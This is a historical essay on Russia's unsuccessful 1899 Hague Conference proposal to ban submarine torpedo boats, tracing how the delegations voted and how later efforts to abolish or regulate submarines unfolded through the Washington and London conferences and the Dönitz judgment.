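# The failed proposal to ban submarines at the 1899 Hague Conference, and what it shows about banning useful weapons

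## What Russia proposed in 1899

In January 1899 the Russian government proposed that states prohibit the use in naval war of submarine torpedo boats, small vessels that attack with torpedoes while submerged. Delegates of 26 states discussed the proposal at the first Hague Peace Conference, held in the Netherlands from 18 May to 29 July 1899, but adopted no rule on submarines. The proposal was a minor item at a conference that historians remember mainly for its code of land warfare and for founding the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Writers on arms control still discuss it because it looks like a test of whether states will renounce a weapon that works. Some now apply the case to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Whether it is a good test depends on exactly what Russia asked for and what submarines could do at the time.

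### Why Nicholas II called a conference

On 24 August 1898 Count Mikhail Muraviev, the Russian foreign minister, surprised the diplomats at his weekly reception in St Petersburg with a note proposing, on behalf of Tsar Nicholas II, a conference on ending the growth of armaments. In the note, which the American delegate Holls (1900) printed in full in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*, Muraviev complained mainly that states were spending hundreds of millions on weapons that would lose all their value "in consequence of some fresh discovery in the same field". He told the British ambassador, Sir Charles Scott, that the tsar was not inviting general disarmament and expected only gradual effects. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, similarly describes the aim as stopping the growth of armaments without changing their existing level or the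 balance of power.

According to the American historian Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law*, Muraviev, the finance minister Sergei Witte and General Kuropatkin spent the summer of 1898 trying to avoid replacing Russia's antiquated artillery with an expensive new kind. Their discussions widened to armaments in general and led to the note. Hull saw no reason to doubt the tsar's sincerity, but Carlton Hayes, in a passage that Econlib reproduces, held that Witte pushed the tsar and Muraviev into the proposal for "very realistic considerations". Hayashi, in *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*, reports that some historians credit the influence of Jan Bloch, a financier who wrote on the mounting burden of modern war, while sceptics see a militarily inferior Russia trying to narrow the gap with its rivals. Nikolaev and Pavlova (2025),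 in *Reasons and prerequisites for the Russian initiative*, instead emphasise Russia's role in building modern international law. These readings can be partly reconciled, since a government that could not afford the next round of weapons had good reason to want it called off and could also believe in peace.

Muraviev sent a second note, the Russian circular, on 11 January 1899 (30 December 1898 in the Russian calendar). It set the conference's programme by listing eight subjects, from a freeze on forces and military budgets to mediation and arbitration. Submarines came fourth. Russia did not commit itself to any of the eight, and Muraviev told Scott that his government might be unable to support some of them at the conference. The submarine ban therefore began as a topic for discussion, and Russia did not stake much on it.

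The reception was cool. The Spectator found the continental press respectful but "uniformly discouraging", and reported a Viennese newspaper's suspicion that Russia was anxious to prevent a war because it expected one. George Goschen, Britain's navy minister, complained privately of "absurdities & impossibilities in every line". Anderson points out in *"Jacky" Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference* that Britain had for nearly fifty years stayed away from any conference that might restrict naval warfare, and five of Muraviev's eight subjects touched on naval warfare. The proposal was more awkward for France, Russia's ally and the country furthest ahead with submarines. According to a Dutch newspaper report of 17 January, summarised in the blog post *Russian proposal to bannish submarines and the French response* (2011), the circular arrived on the same day that the Paris daily *Le Matin* opened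 a national campaign to build another submarine. The Dutch newspaper thought that relations between the two allies had cooled.

### How a proposal became a rule

The Dutch government, as host, invited every state with a regular diplomatic mission in St Petersburg, plus Luxembourg, Montenegro and Siam. Twenty of the 26 participants were European. The others were China, Japan, Persia, Siam, the United States and Mexico. Each state had one vote regardless of the size of its delegation, so landlocked Luxembourg's vote counted as much as Britain's.

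The conference divided its work among three commissions. The First Commission, under the Belgian statesman Auguste Beernaert, dealt with armaments and weapons and had a military and a naval subcommission. A proposal about ships went first to the naval subcommission, where the Dutch delegate A. P. C. van Karnebeek presided and naval officers did most of the talking, often after asking their governments for instructions. A reporter then wrote up the result for the First Commission, which debated and voted on it, and the full conference decided in plenary session whether to give final approval. The naval subcommission met seven times between 26 May and 30 June, and the plenary took up the First Commission's report on 21 July. The officers in the subcommission had limited authority. Vice Admiral Sir John Fisher, the British naval expert, was a "technical delegate", for example, and Anderson notes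 that he could cast Britain's vote only on the direction of one of its two plenipotentiaries, the diplomats with authority to bind the government.

Even a large majority could not impose a rule on any state. Under the Final Act of the International Peace Conference, each convention and declaration was a separate instrument, which governments could sign until the end of 1899 or decline, as Britain and the United States declined the declaration against gas shells. Treaties on the law of war also usually had a general participation clause, which, as Hayashi explains, made the rules apply only where every state in the war had accepted them. A state that signed a submarine ban would therefore probably have been free of it in a war against a state that had not. But this legal protection would have been of limited practical use, since a navy that had neglected submarines for ten years could not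 produce them, or trained crews, in the week that war broke out. States therefore had reason to cast a conditional vote, which supported a prohibition only if all the other states accepted it too.

### The wording of the fourth point

The fourth point of the circular contains two largely unrelated proposals. In the translation that Holls printed, states would agree not to use "submarine torpedo-boats or plungers, or other similar engines of destruction" in naval warfare. "Plungers" are boats that dive. States would also promise "not to construct, in the future, vessels with rams", a ram being a reinforced bow for holing another ship by running into it. In his account of the conference's debates, Holls gave a slightly different version, with "naval battles" in place of "naval warfare" and "diving torpedo boats" in place of "plungers".

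Russia asked governments to promise not to build rams, but for submarines it asked only for a promise not to use them in naval warfare or, in the narrower version, in battle. A government could have accepted the submarine clause as written and still designed, built and exercised submarines in peacetime. It is hard to tell whether Muraviev's officials intended this or merely drafted in haste. Either way, once a war had started, a signatory would have had to trust its rivals not to use the submarines they had already built.

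The Russian circular singled out vessels that dived. On a generous reading, its vaguest phrase, "other similar engines of destruction", might cover torpedoes in general, but people overstate the proposal when they summarise it, as they sometimes do, as a ban on submarines and torpedoes. By 1899 a torpedo usually meant a self-propelled underwater weapon (in older usage the word also covered moored mines), and navies already carried such weapons on surface ships, including small, fast torpedo boats built for the purpose.

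Naval officers at the time read it that way. In a memorandum of 10 May 1899, which Anderson quotes, Captain Reginald Custance, the British director of naval intelligence, attacked nearly everything in the Russian programme except the submarine ban, which he wanted to support. He added that it would be in Britain's interest to prohibit "mines and torpedoes of all kinds" as well, so he probably did not think the Russian proposal already covered them. Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate and the best-known naval theorist of the day, said while arguing about gas shells at the conference that people had once denounced torpedoes as cruel and perfidious and that navies now employed them "without scruple". Nobody seems to have replied that Russia had just proposed to abolish them. The looser summary is old, though. Hull put his account of the debate under the heading "Torpedo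 Boats and Rams" and ended it by reporting that the delegates passed no resolution "on the use of torpedo boats", which a hasty reader could take to mean all torpedo boats.

### The submarine in 1899

In the spring of 1899, France was effectively the only country with credible submarines in naval service. It had launched the small *Gymnote* in 1888 and the much larger *Gustave Zédé* in 1893. In the United States, John Holland was testing a promising boat, which the US Navy bought in 1900. Britain had none, and when it later decided to build some, it had to use Holland's design because no other was available, as Fyfe (1902) admitted in *Submarine Warfare*. Most delegates at The Hague were therefore debating a weapon their own navies had never operated.

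Admiral Sir Edmund Fremantle, who wrote the introduction to Fyfe's book, is a useful witness because he neither invented submarines nor dismissed them. He began with the hand-cranked Confederate boat that sank the Union sloop *Housatonic* off Charleston during the American Civil War. The boat was about 35 feet long, made some 4 knots in smooth water and could stay down for half an hour. It had sunk and drowned men before the attack, and it was lost with its whole crew during the attack. In 1899 it was still the only submarine to have sunk a warship. By 1902, Fremantle reported, the *Gustave Zédé* or a Holland could stay under water for nine or ten hours without inconvenience to the crew.

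Fyfe, a submarine enthusiast, wrote that a submerged boat was "more helpless than an ordinary vessel in the densest of fogs", and he doubted the periscope. The submarine was also slower than a surface torpedo boat and had a shorter range. A cruiser that kept moving at 10 knots or more, at some distance from a port, had little to fear except a lucky chance. Fyfe still wanted more speed, better appliances for seeing under water and better longitudinal stability, to keep the boat level from bow to stern so that it neither broke the surface nor dived by accident. These judgements date from 1902, and the boats of 1899 were if anything worse.

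The torpedo had matured sooner than the boat. Fremantle had described the Whitehead torpedo, the standard self-propelled type, thirty years earlier, and he set the old figures beside the new ones:

| | About 1872 | 1902 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 to 7½ knots | 30 knots |
| Range | 1,000 yards | 2,000 yards |
| Explosive charge | 67 lb of gun-cotton | 200 lb of gun-cotton |

At those speeds, the older weapon took about four minutes to travel 1,000 yards, and the newer one about a minute. The newer one also had a gyroscope to keep it on course. With such a weapon, a slow boat whose crew could see little could be dangerous if it got within range unseen.

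A submarine was designed to get close to its target, and the obvious targets were blockading ships. A stronger navy traditionally stationed heavy ships off an enemy's ports to keep his fleet in and stop his trade. Surface torpedo boats had already made this risky at night, but the big ships could find them with searchlights and hit them with quick-firing guns. Fremantle thought both defences were nearly useless against a boat that showed only its small cupola above the water, and he concluded that close blockade by large vessels had become impossible. He could see no antidote. Owning submarines did not help either, because one submarine could not protect a fleet against another. Custance had reached much the same view before the conference met. He called the submarine "the arm of the weaker navy" and argued that mines and torpedoes had already taken away whatever advantage the superior navy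 had gained from steam.

Submarines were also much cheaper than battleships. The frontispiece of Fyfe's book, captioned "David and Goliath", shows the 75-ton *Holland* beside the Russian battleship *Retvisan*, which at 12,700 tons had about 170 times its displacement. A navy that lost several such boats and their crews in sinking one battleship would still have come out well ahead in money. In December 1907, after Russia had lost most of its battle fleet to Japan, a Lieutenant Riznitch argued to the Russian Navy League that submarines were the cheaper choice. The Times' *The Future of the Navy* (1907) reported his argument that a new battle fleet would cost 1,500 million roubles, plus 250 million a year, which Russia could not afford, while submarines would protect its coasts for less. It therefore seems odd that in 1899 a government worried about the cost of armaments proposed banning one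 of the few weapons that promised a cheap defence. The likeliest explanation is in the tsar's first note, which complained that new discoveries made existing weapons worthless. Russia had already paid for battleships, and submarines could reduce their value even if they made the next fleet cheaper.

Officers disagreed about how far submarines would develop. Fremantle expected a better torpedo boat, important but limited, that people would fear less as they grew used to it. Sir Edward Reed, a former chief constructor of the Royal Navy who contributed a chapter to the same book, expected ocean-going submarines to travel great distances under water and to be developed "to an extent as yet anticipated by very few of us".

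### Prohibitions, rules on use and limits

Russia proposed a prohibition, a rule that forbids a weapon altogether. Although the proposal banned using submarine torpedo boats in naval war rather than building them, it left no lawful way to use one there against any target. A rule on use, by contrast, leaves the weapon lawful and limits how, or against whom, a state may use it. The same conference adopted such a rule for the sea when it agreed that warships must respect military hospital ships and may not capture them, which did not require any navy to give up guns or torpedoes.

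Russia also proposed limits on numbers and budgets at The Hague. Captain Scheine of the Russian navy asked the powers to fix their naval budgets for three years, and to publish in advance the total tonnage they meant to build and the number of officers and men in their navies. They could still choose which types of ship to build. Such a limit roughly preserves the balance between rivals, while a ban does the most harm to whichever state was relying on the banned weapon.

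The three kinds of rule also differ in how easily one state can check whether another is complying. Keefer, in *Great Britain and naval arms control*, argues that limits on warships were more practical before 1914 than historians have assumed, because large ships took a long time to build and naval attachés, the officers posted to embassies, could watch the work. This argument applies better to battleships than to a 75-ton boat, which a yard could build indoors. The Russian text also didn't ban building submarines, so an attaché who saw one under construction would not have found a violation.

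## How the delegations divided, and why no ban followed

The naval subcommission first met on 26 May 1899 and had considered the submarine clause by 31 May, when Fisher reported the result to London. Van Karnebeek, in the chair, began by saying that if any state adopted "these terrible engines of war", the rest should be free to use them too. He may have meant this as common sense, but it shaped the debate. The delegates discussed whether every state would give up the submarine, and nobody seems to have asked whether a smaller group might.

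### What each delegation said

Hull summarised the discussion from the official French record. The delegates of Britain, Germany, Russia, Japan, Italy and Denmark said their countries would vote for the ban only if the vote was unanimous. Mahan wanted to leave the American government entirely free to use submarines, though he would wait for the other delegates' decisions. The Austro-Hungarian delegate wanted to keep them for defending seaports and roadsteads (sheltered anchorages outside ports). The French delegate also called their purpose eminently defensive. The delegates of the Netherlands, Siam, and Sweden and Norway (two kingdoms under one crown, with one vote) agreed with him because they considered the submarine the rightful weapon of "the small and feeble".

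Nobody in this summary argued that submarines were inhumane. Van Karnebeek's "terrible" was about the strongest criticism anyone made of them. When the conference discussed gas shells, by contrast, supporters of a ban called the shells treacherous and cruel and compared them to poisoned drinking water. Hull recorded no reasons from the six states that offered conditional support, so we have to infer their motives from other evidence.

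Some of that evidence comes from the other half of Russia's fourth point, the promise not to build warships with rams. Hull named the states on each side of the First Commission's vote on rams. The table compares those votes with what the same states had said about submarines in the subcommission.

| State | Banning submarine torpedo boats | Banning new rams |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, if all agree | Yes, if all agree |
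| Italy | Yes, if all agree | Yes, if all agree |
| Japan | Yes, if all agree | Yes, if all agree |
| Germany | Yes, if all agree | No |
| Denmark | Yes, if all agree | No |
| Russia | Yes, if all agree | Not among the listed voters |
| United States | Wanted to stay free | Yes, if all agree |
| Netherlands | No | Yes, if all agree |
| France | No | Yes |
| Siam | No | Yes |
| Austria-Hungary | No | No |
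| Sweden and Norway | No | No |

Only five of the twelve took the same position on both weapons. France refused to give up submarines but voted without any condition to stop building rams, so it had no general objection to restricting naval weapons. Among the small states, Denmark's delegate, de Bille, said that the ram gave small ships their only chance of defeating large ones, and the Dutch and the Siamese made the same argument for the submarine. Yet Denmark would have given up submarines and kept rams, while the Netherlands and Siam would have done the reverse. Each government seems to have judged each weapon by what it would do for its own navy.

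### Ten votes to nine

The First Commission then voted on the Russian proposal. According to a footnote in Hull, ten states voted for it and nine, including the United States, voted against. Hull named no other voter. Nineteen of the 26 states voted, so if the six conditional supporters and six opponents in the subcommission all kept their positions, four more states voted for the proposal and three more against. This is a guess, since delegations sometimes changed their positions between stages.

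Hull's footnote seems to conflict with the sentence to which he attached it, which says that opinion was so divided that neither the subcommission, nor the commission, nor the conference attempted any formal resolution on the subject. Both statements can be true if the vote only tested opinion on the Russian proposal. It showed that the commission was split almost in half, and there was then no point in drafting a declaration for the plenary. The conference expressed a wish that governments should study new types of naval gun further, but it expressed no such wish about submarines. Holls, a member of the American delegation, reported the outcome on rams, naval guns and gas shells in his account of the naval proposals but did not mention the submarine vote. Later readers understandably thought that the conference had simply rejected the proposal.

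Anderson, who used Scott's (1920) English edition of the official record, *The Proceedings of the Hague Peace Conferences*, gives a fairer account. He writes that Fisher argued for banning both submarines and new rams if all nations agreed, and won the support of a majority, including Germany and Russia. He says both proposals then failed because they were not unanimous, with the United States and France leading the opposition. This fits what we know of the submarine vote, but it cannot be right about rams. France voted for that ban, the United States was willing to join a unanimous one, and Germany voted against it.

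### How a conditional vote works

A government may want every state to give up submarines but fear giving them up alone more than any other outcome. Voting yes without conditions risks that outcome, while voting no forfeits the chance of a general ban. A conditional vote avoids both problems and has no drawback for the government.

The drawback is that a single refusal releases every conditional supporter, so if 25 of 26 states accept a ban on condition that all do, none is bound. In the submarine vote, ten states were in favour and nine refused. If the six states that had stated a condition in the subcommission were among the ten, the refusals released them and left at most four, which may have had conditions of their own. No state was bound in any case, because nobody had written a declaration to sign.

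The condition was also broader than the supporters' interests required. Britain had no reason to fear submarines from Siam, or from Luxembourg, which was landlocked. It could have offered to accept the ban if France, Russia and Germany did, which would have made clear whose refusal mattered. As far as the record shows, no delegate proposed anything like this, perhaps because the chairman had begun by talking about all nations. The offer would not have saved the ban, since France said no.

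When one state refuses to join a ban, states that made their support conditional on unanimity are free to withdraw, but the vote on gas shells shows that they may not. According to Hull, Van Karnebeek told the First Commission that six states had voted for that ban only on condition of unanimity (Holls counted just one, Britain). Mahan refused to support it, and Britain voted no in the plenary, but all the other states still supported the ban, and 24 of the 26 signed the declaration. Anderson adds that Fisher changed his vote to gain American support against a ban on expanding bullets, which was aimed at Britain. Mahan's refusal therefore gave Fisher a respectable formal reason for a vote that he was casting as part of a bargain. The British government accepted the gas declaration in 1907, although the United States still had not.

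The ten supporters of the submarine ban did not go ahead without the nine opponents because the nine included France, the only country with credible submarines in service. A declaration without France would have committed the signatories to giving up a weapon that most of them did not have, while leaving the existing boats in service. The gas declaration, by contrast, had one determined opponent and covered a shell that no navy yet had.

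The naval delegates were also unwilling to have compliance checked. Anderson quotes a secret memorandum from the end of the conference in which Fisher reported that none of them had "the slightest inclination" to accept international inspection of limits on armaments or budgets.

### What each side stood to gain

Britain's interest is the best documented. Custance, the naval intelligence director, expected a ban to make British blockades much more efficient. Neither he nor Fisher liked such rules in general. When the delegates discussed limits on new weapons, Fisher told them that such limits would endanger "civilized peoples" at war with "savage tribes", a phrase that Anderson traces to the Admiralty's own position paper. Fisher also objected that states would have to disclose their existing designs. He could have used both arguments against a submarine ban, but he supported the ban. The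 Admiralty was just as selective about seabed telegraph cables. It wanted the law left unsettled because the power with command of the sea would control the cables in wartime regardless of the law.

France had the opposite interest. In 1898 it had come close to war with Britain at Fashoda over territory in Africa, and Fisher inferred from the distribution of the French fleet that the French still thought a war with Britain more likely than one with Germany. In such a war they would probably have faced a British blockade, and they had spent more than a decade developing a boat that could threaten the blockading ships. The French public had also taken an interest. *Le Matin* had started its appeal for another submarine with 500 francs of its own, according to *Russian proposal to bannish submarines*. The French delegate's description of the boats as defensive was fair for 1899, when they were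 slow and had a short range, but it did not reassure the British, whose ships would have been the targets.

The small states' argument is worth taking seriously because it applies to more than submarines. A country that cannot afford battleships may be able to afford a few cheap boats that make an enemy cautious about using its own battleships. Banning the boats but not the battleships makes weak countries weaker, even though the rule is the same for everyone. Russia's proposed freeze on naval budgets would not have made up for this.

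However, a large navy can also buy submarines, and more of them. The Dutch, the Siamese and the Scandinavians had no credible submarines in service in 1899, so they were defending an option that might not prove worth having. The argument also failed to persuade Denmark, a small country with good reason to think about coastal defence. Hull did not explain the Danish position, and it is hard to explain.

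The United States objected on more general grounds. In its instructions to the delegation, which Hull quoted, the State Department under John Hay gave three reasons for doubting the value of restrictions on weapons. First, periods of peace had grown longer as war became more costly and destructive, so making war milder might not make it rarer. Second, it was "by no means clear" that the United States should restrain "the inventive genius of our people" in devising means of defence. Third, states at war would be tempted to break such an agreement. The second reason applied directly to submarines, because Holland was then testing his boat. The ram was an old device that left little to invent, which may be why the Americans were willing to give it up.

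Hay's government wanted arbitration from the conference and had little interest in arms control. A cable from Washington of 23 March, reprinted in Papers Past's *The Peace Conference*, said the coming instructions would describe American armaments as already far below what they should be. One annex to the instructions, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Instructions to the International (Peace) Conference at The Hague, 1899*, traced American proposals for settling disputes peacefully back to a vote of the Massachusetts senate in 1832.

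Accounts of Mahan's role differ. Anderson puts the United States among the leaders of the opposition to the submarine ban, whereas in Hull's summary Mahan reserved his government's freedom and waited to hear from the other delegates. Either way, the United States certainly voted against the ban in the First Commission. Mahan's theory of sea power, which centred on command of the sea by a superior fleet, did not dictate that vote. Custance, whom Anderson describes as an advocate of the same theory, concluded that the submarine should be banned. The two men differed because Custance was advising the navy that already had command of the sea, while Mahan was speaking for a country that had told its delegates to protect its freedom to invent.

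### Did the naval powers reject the ban?

Five of the eight states with the largest navies said they would accept the Russian proposal if everyone did, although accounts of the episode often say that states with naval interests rejected it. The eight were Britain, France, Russia, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United States and Austria-Hungary. Britain, whose navy was by far the largest, was among the five. The other three opposed the ban. The other known opponents were the Netherlands, Siam, and Sweden and Norway, which had no naval interests beyond those of any country with a coast.

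Conditional support can be a polite refusal, but treating it that way in every case would make Russia an opponent of its own proposal. It would also obscure what the opponents had in common. Apart from the United States, the known opponents were states that expected to defend a coast or a port against a stronger fleet. They saw the submarine as useful for that purpose, and they had no other weapon as cheap.

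Russia fits this pattern badly. Fisher believed that in a war against Britain alone the Russians would keep their fleet in harbour, and submarines are most useful to a fleet blockaded in harbour. The Russian naval delegate told him that Russia was building its fleet against Japan and Germany and had no designs on Britain, which, if true, made a British blockade less of a worry. Still, the proposal was odd for a government that, as Hawkins describes it, wanted to preserve the balance of power, because a submarine ban would have shifted that balance towards Britain.

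Fisher noted with some surprise in his secret memorandum that the Russians had made no real effort to support the ban, although the tsar's programme had asked for it. When Scheine failed to get agreement on rams, he suggested that warships should cover their rams in peacetime to reduce the danger in collisions. Hull mentioned no such fallback for submarines. Perhaps the Russians dropped the matter out of regard for their French allies. This would explain why they included submarines in January and neglected them in May, but I know of no document that confirms it.

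### Was Britain's conditional yes sincere?

There are good reasons to be suspicious of Britain's conditional yes. In January Goschen, the navy minister, had written to the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, that every power's main aim would be to make another appear responsible for "the inevitable collapse" of the conference. In May he assumed that the delegation's main instruction would be to let others make the first move. Britain had no submarines to give up, and a British official could easily have guessed that France would refuse, so a conditional yes made Britain look cooperative without requiring any sacrifice.

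Fisher's reputation has encouraged this reading. In old age he claimed that Salisbury had sent him to The Hague to fight, and the historian Avner Offer called him "no respecter of the laws of war". Anderson argues that this picture rests largely on Fisher's own memoirs and on an article that his friend W. T. Stead published in 1910, more than ten years after the conference. Anderson found no contemporary record of the most violent remarks attributed to Fisher. Goschen had recommended Fisher because he knew a great deal and was "cunning", though Goschen doubted that he spoke much French.

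The Admiralty's papers are better evidence than Fisher's character. Custance backed the ban in a confidential memorandum that was otherwise hostile to the Russian programme, so he was hardly trying to seem agreeable. The Admiralty approved of Fisher's efforts once it heard of them. The British government was also willing to refuse proposals openly. When Scheine suggested limits on naval guns and armour, Holls recalled, London rejected them by cable "very promptly". The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* recounts that Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington Conference of 1921–22, although by then it had its own to give up.

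So the British probably did want the ban, but not enough to make concessions for it. Fisher was prepared to trade his vote on gas shells for American help over expanding bullets, but Anderson describes no similar offer to win French or American consent on submarines. It is less clear whether the Admiralty would have accepted a binding treaty if France had unexpectedly agreed. In June it resisted putting even the rules on hospital ships into a convention, and Custance wanted to issue them as instructions to the fleet instead. But those rules restricted what the stronger navy could do at sea, while a submarine ban would mainly have restricted its enemies.

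## Later attempts to abolish or restrain submarines

Nobody proposed banning submarines at the second Hague conference in 1907. Even in 1899, Russia had abstained on its own proposal, Denmark had ended up opposing it, and Siam supporting it, according to the list of votes reproduced in Mallison's *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*. By 1907 most of the major navies had submarines, and the Russians had learned to fear them. When two of their battleships struck Japanese mines off Port Arthur in April 1904, the crews fired wildly into the water, apparently believing that submarines were attacking.

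The delegates of 1907 did agree to a rule on torpedoes in Hague Convention VIII, which deals mainly with sea mines. It forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target. As Mallison points out, a torpedo that has missed has already lost its main military value, so the rule only stopped navies from using spent torpedoes as floating mines. Although this is formally a prohibition, navies could still use torpedoes that became harmless after a miss. They gave up almost nothing by accepting the rule, since a drifting live torpedo could just as easily sink one of their own ships.

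### The war on merchant shipping, 1914–1918

In 1899 the delegates had discussed submarines mainly as a way of defending ports and coasts, but in the First World War Germany used them mainly against merchant shipping. The older law of prize allowed a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and to capture it if it was hostile or carried forbidden cargo. The warship could sink it only in special circumstances and after taking off the people on board. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would destroy enemy merchant ships around the British Isles even when it could not save their crews. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people.

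The early losses were bearable. New construction roughly replaced all the merchant tonnage lost up to September 1915, according to the historian Paul Halpern, cited in 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law*. Losses peaked in 1917, after Germany lifted its remaining restrictions. The Naval Submarine League puts the total for the war at 5,234 ships and 12,185,832 tons. By a British count, Germany lost 203 of its 375 submarines. But Britain had to keep an average of 3,000 surface craft at work against the nine or ten submarines operating in its Atlantic approaches at any one time.

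Britain first responded by treating submarine crews as criminals. Early in the war it held 39 survivors from two German boats in naval detention barracks, some of them in solitary confinement. Germany put the same number of British officers in solitary confinement, and Britain gave up the policy. After the war the victors banned submarines, but only for the defeated countries. The peace treaties forbade Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to build or acquire any submarine, "even for commercial purposes". A similar treaty with Turkey never came into force. Britain released Germany from the ban in 1935.

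### Washington, 1921–22

On 22 December 1921 Lord Lee, Britain's navy minister, asked the naval conference in Washington for the "total and final abolition" of submarines. He offered to scrap the British submarine fleet, which he put at 100 boats and 80,000 tons, if the other powers did the same. Lee also disputed the small states' argument of 1899 that submarines were a good defence for a weak navy. He said the First World War had shown otherwise, since millions of British and American troops had crossed the sea without losing a man except on hospital ships. He argued that submarines were effective only against merchant shipping, and that their attacks on it had killed 20,000 civilians.

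France, Italy and Japan opposed him. Admiral de Bon of France replied that the submarine was a comparatively cheap weapon for nations without a large navy, and that it could do some damage to trade even within "the limits of honorable warfare".

The Americans were less open about their position. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes, who chaired the conference, read out an advisory committee's report defending submarines. The committee compared a submarine waiting for a warship to infantry lying in ambush, which nobody considered illegal. Hughes said he was not giving his government's opinion. But as the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out in 1927, the American delegation later told the president that it had presented the report as its government's position.

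Hughes then tried to limit submarine tonnage. He had first proposed 90,000 tons each for the United States and Britain. He now proposed 60,000 tons each, with France, Japan and Italy keeping what they had. France had about 31,000 tons and insisted on 90,000. Japan also rejected the plan. Arthur Balfour, for Britain, said the French boats were meant for destroying commerce, and the plan failed.

That left a rule on use, which the American delegate Elihu Root proposed. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) sets out its terms. A submarine had to order a merchant ship to stop for a search before seizing it, could attack only if the ship refused to cooperate, and could not destroy it until the passengers and crew were safe. If it could not meet these conditions, it had to let the ship go. Anyone who broke the rules, even under orders, would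 be liable to punishment "as if for an act of piracy". The public strongly supported restraint. The American military lawyer W. Hays Parks, whom Watts cites, counted 400,000 letters and telegrams to the American delegation for restricting submarines and 4,000 for their free use.

The delegates accepted Root's rules unanimously but did not define "merchant ship". When Senator Schanzer of Italy asked what the term meant, Root answered that no term in international law "had been better understood". Schanzer nevertheless recorded that Italy took it to mean unarmed ships. The main naval treaty from the same conference allowed states to strengthen the decks of merchant ships in peacetime so that the ships could carry guns in war.

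The submarine treaty never took effect because all five powers had to ratify it and France did not. The U.S. Naval Institute reported in 1927 that the other four had already ratified it, so Mallison's claim elsewhere that they refused after France did is probably wrong.

### London, 1930 and 1936

By 1927 the United States had changed its position, and President Coolidge told his delegates to a naval conference in Geneva to say they were willing to abolish submarines. However, France and Italy stayed away, Japan wanted to keep its submarines, and the conference failed.

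Britain proposed abolition again in London in 1930, this time with American support. A. V. Alexander, the navy minister, added crew safety to the older arguments. Accidents had killed at least 570 submariners in the five main navies since 1918. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, argued that in any future war states with submarines would be under a strong, "perhaps irresistible temptation" to use them in whatever way worked best. If he was right, rules on how submarines could be used would fail in wartime, and only a ban would help.

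Japan, which in 1899 had been willing to join a ban if it was unanimous, now argued that a country of scattered islands needed an inexpensive way to guard its waters. France opposed abolition at greater length, though it agreed that unrestricted attacks on trade should be illegal. Italy did not object in principle, provided that all the naval powers agreed and drastically cut their other armaments.

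The conference settled for limits on submarines and another rule on their use. With a few exceptions, a submarine could not exceed 2,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 5.1 inches, and Britain, the United States and Japan each accepted a limit of 52,700 tons for their total submarine fleet. Article 22 of the treaty restated the substance of Root's rules, without the piracy clause. At the next London conference, the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, said that his country would "still press" for abolition. A French admiral replied that the question "should be buried forever", and the conference did not consider abolition further.

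Most of the 1930 treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. On 6 November 1936 the signatories repeated it word for word in a separate document, the London Protocol, and invited all other states to join. Germany did so on 23 November, according to the list of parties kept by the UK Government as depositary (*Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*). A British minister later told the House of Commons that there were 11 signatories and 37 more countries had joined (Hansard, 1938).

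### What the 1936 rule requires of a captain

Suppose that a submarine captain in 1940 sights a merchant ship. Under the Protocol, read together with the older law of prize, he has to proceed as follows:

1. He summons the ship to stop. In practice this means surfacing, or at least revealing that he is there.
2. If the ship persistently refuses to stop, or actively resists a search, he may sink it.
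3. If it stops, he may send men across to inspect its papers and cargo. If they find no grounds for capture, he lets it go.
4. If he is entitled to capture the ship, he would normally put some of his men on board to take it to port.
5. If he wants to sink it instead, he must first put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. The ship's own lifeboats count only if land is close enough, or another vessel is there to pick people up, so that they will be safe in the existing sea and weather.
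6. If he cannot do this, he must leave the ship alone.

A surface cruiser could follow these steps fairly easily because it had speed, heavy guns and men to spare. A submarine depended on staying hidden. On the surface it was slow and fragile, and even an unarmed merchant ship could try to ram it, as the British captain Charles Fryatt did in the First World War. Germany later captured and executed him for it. The merchant ship could also radio the submarine's position while the submarine waited for an answer. A submarine had little room for survivors and few men to sail a captured ship home. Far from land and other vessels, it could hardly ever lawfully sink a ship that obeyed the order to stop.

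The rule applied equally to surface warships, but almost all the burden fell on submarines. It did not restrict attacks on enemy warships, which a submarine could still torpedo without warning. In a 1932 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, one critic complained that the rule was too permissive because a submarine could now torpedo a merchant ship merely for running away, whereas flight had previously justified only capture.

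States made one serious attempt to enforce the rule before the Second World War. In 1937, during the Spanish Civil War, unidentified submarines were attacking neutral shipping in the Mediterranean. Nine states, led by Britain and France, agreed at Nyon in Switzerland to counter-attack and, if possible, destroy any submarine that attacked a merchant ship in breach of the 1936 rule, provided the ship did not belong to either Spanish side. They also called such attacks piracy, which was a change for France, since it had refused to ratify a treaty with a similar clause after the Washington Conference.

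### The Second World War and the Dönitz judgment

Watts reports that no major naval power kept to the Protocol in the Second World War. American submarines had instructions to comply, but after the attack on Pearl Harbor the navy ordered them to wage unrestricted warfare against Japan.

After the war, the Allies' International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and then its whole navy. His lawyer argued that nobody could expect one side to "give up using an effective weapon" after the enemy had made the earlier way of using it impossible.

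The judges did not find Dönitz guilty over his submarines' attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had broken the Protocol by ordering crews to sink neutral ships without warning inside zones that Germany had declared. They also found that his orders against rescuing survivors violated the Protocol. The defence argued that a submarine's own safety had to come before rescue. "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit," the judges replied, in the text on the history website PHDN. Under the Protocol, a commander who could not rescue the people on a merchant ship had to let it pass.

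But the judges did not base Dönitz's sentence "on the ground of his breaches of the international law of submarine warfare". They cited in particular a British Admiralty order, announced on 8 May 1940, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz received ten years in prison on other grounds.

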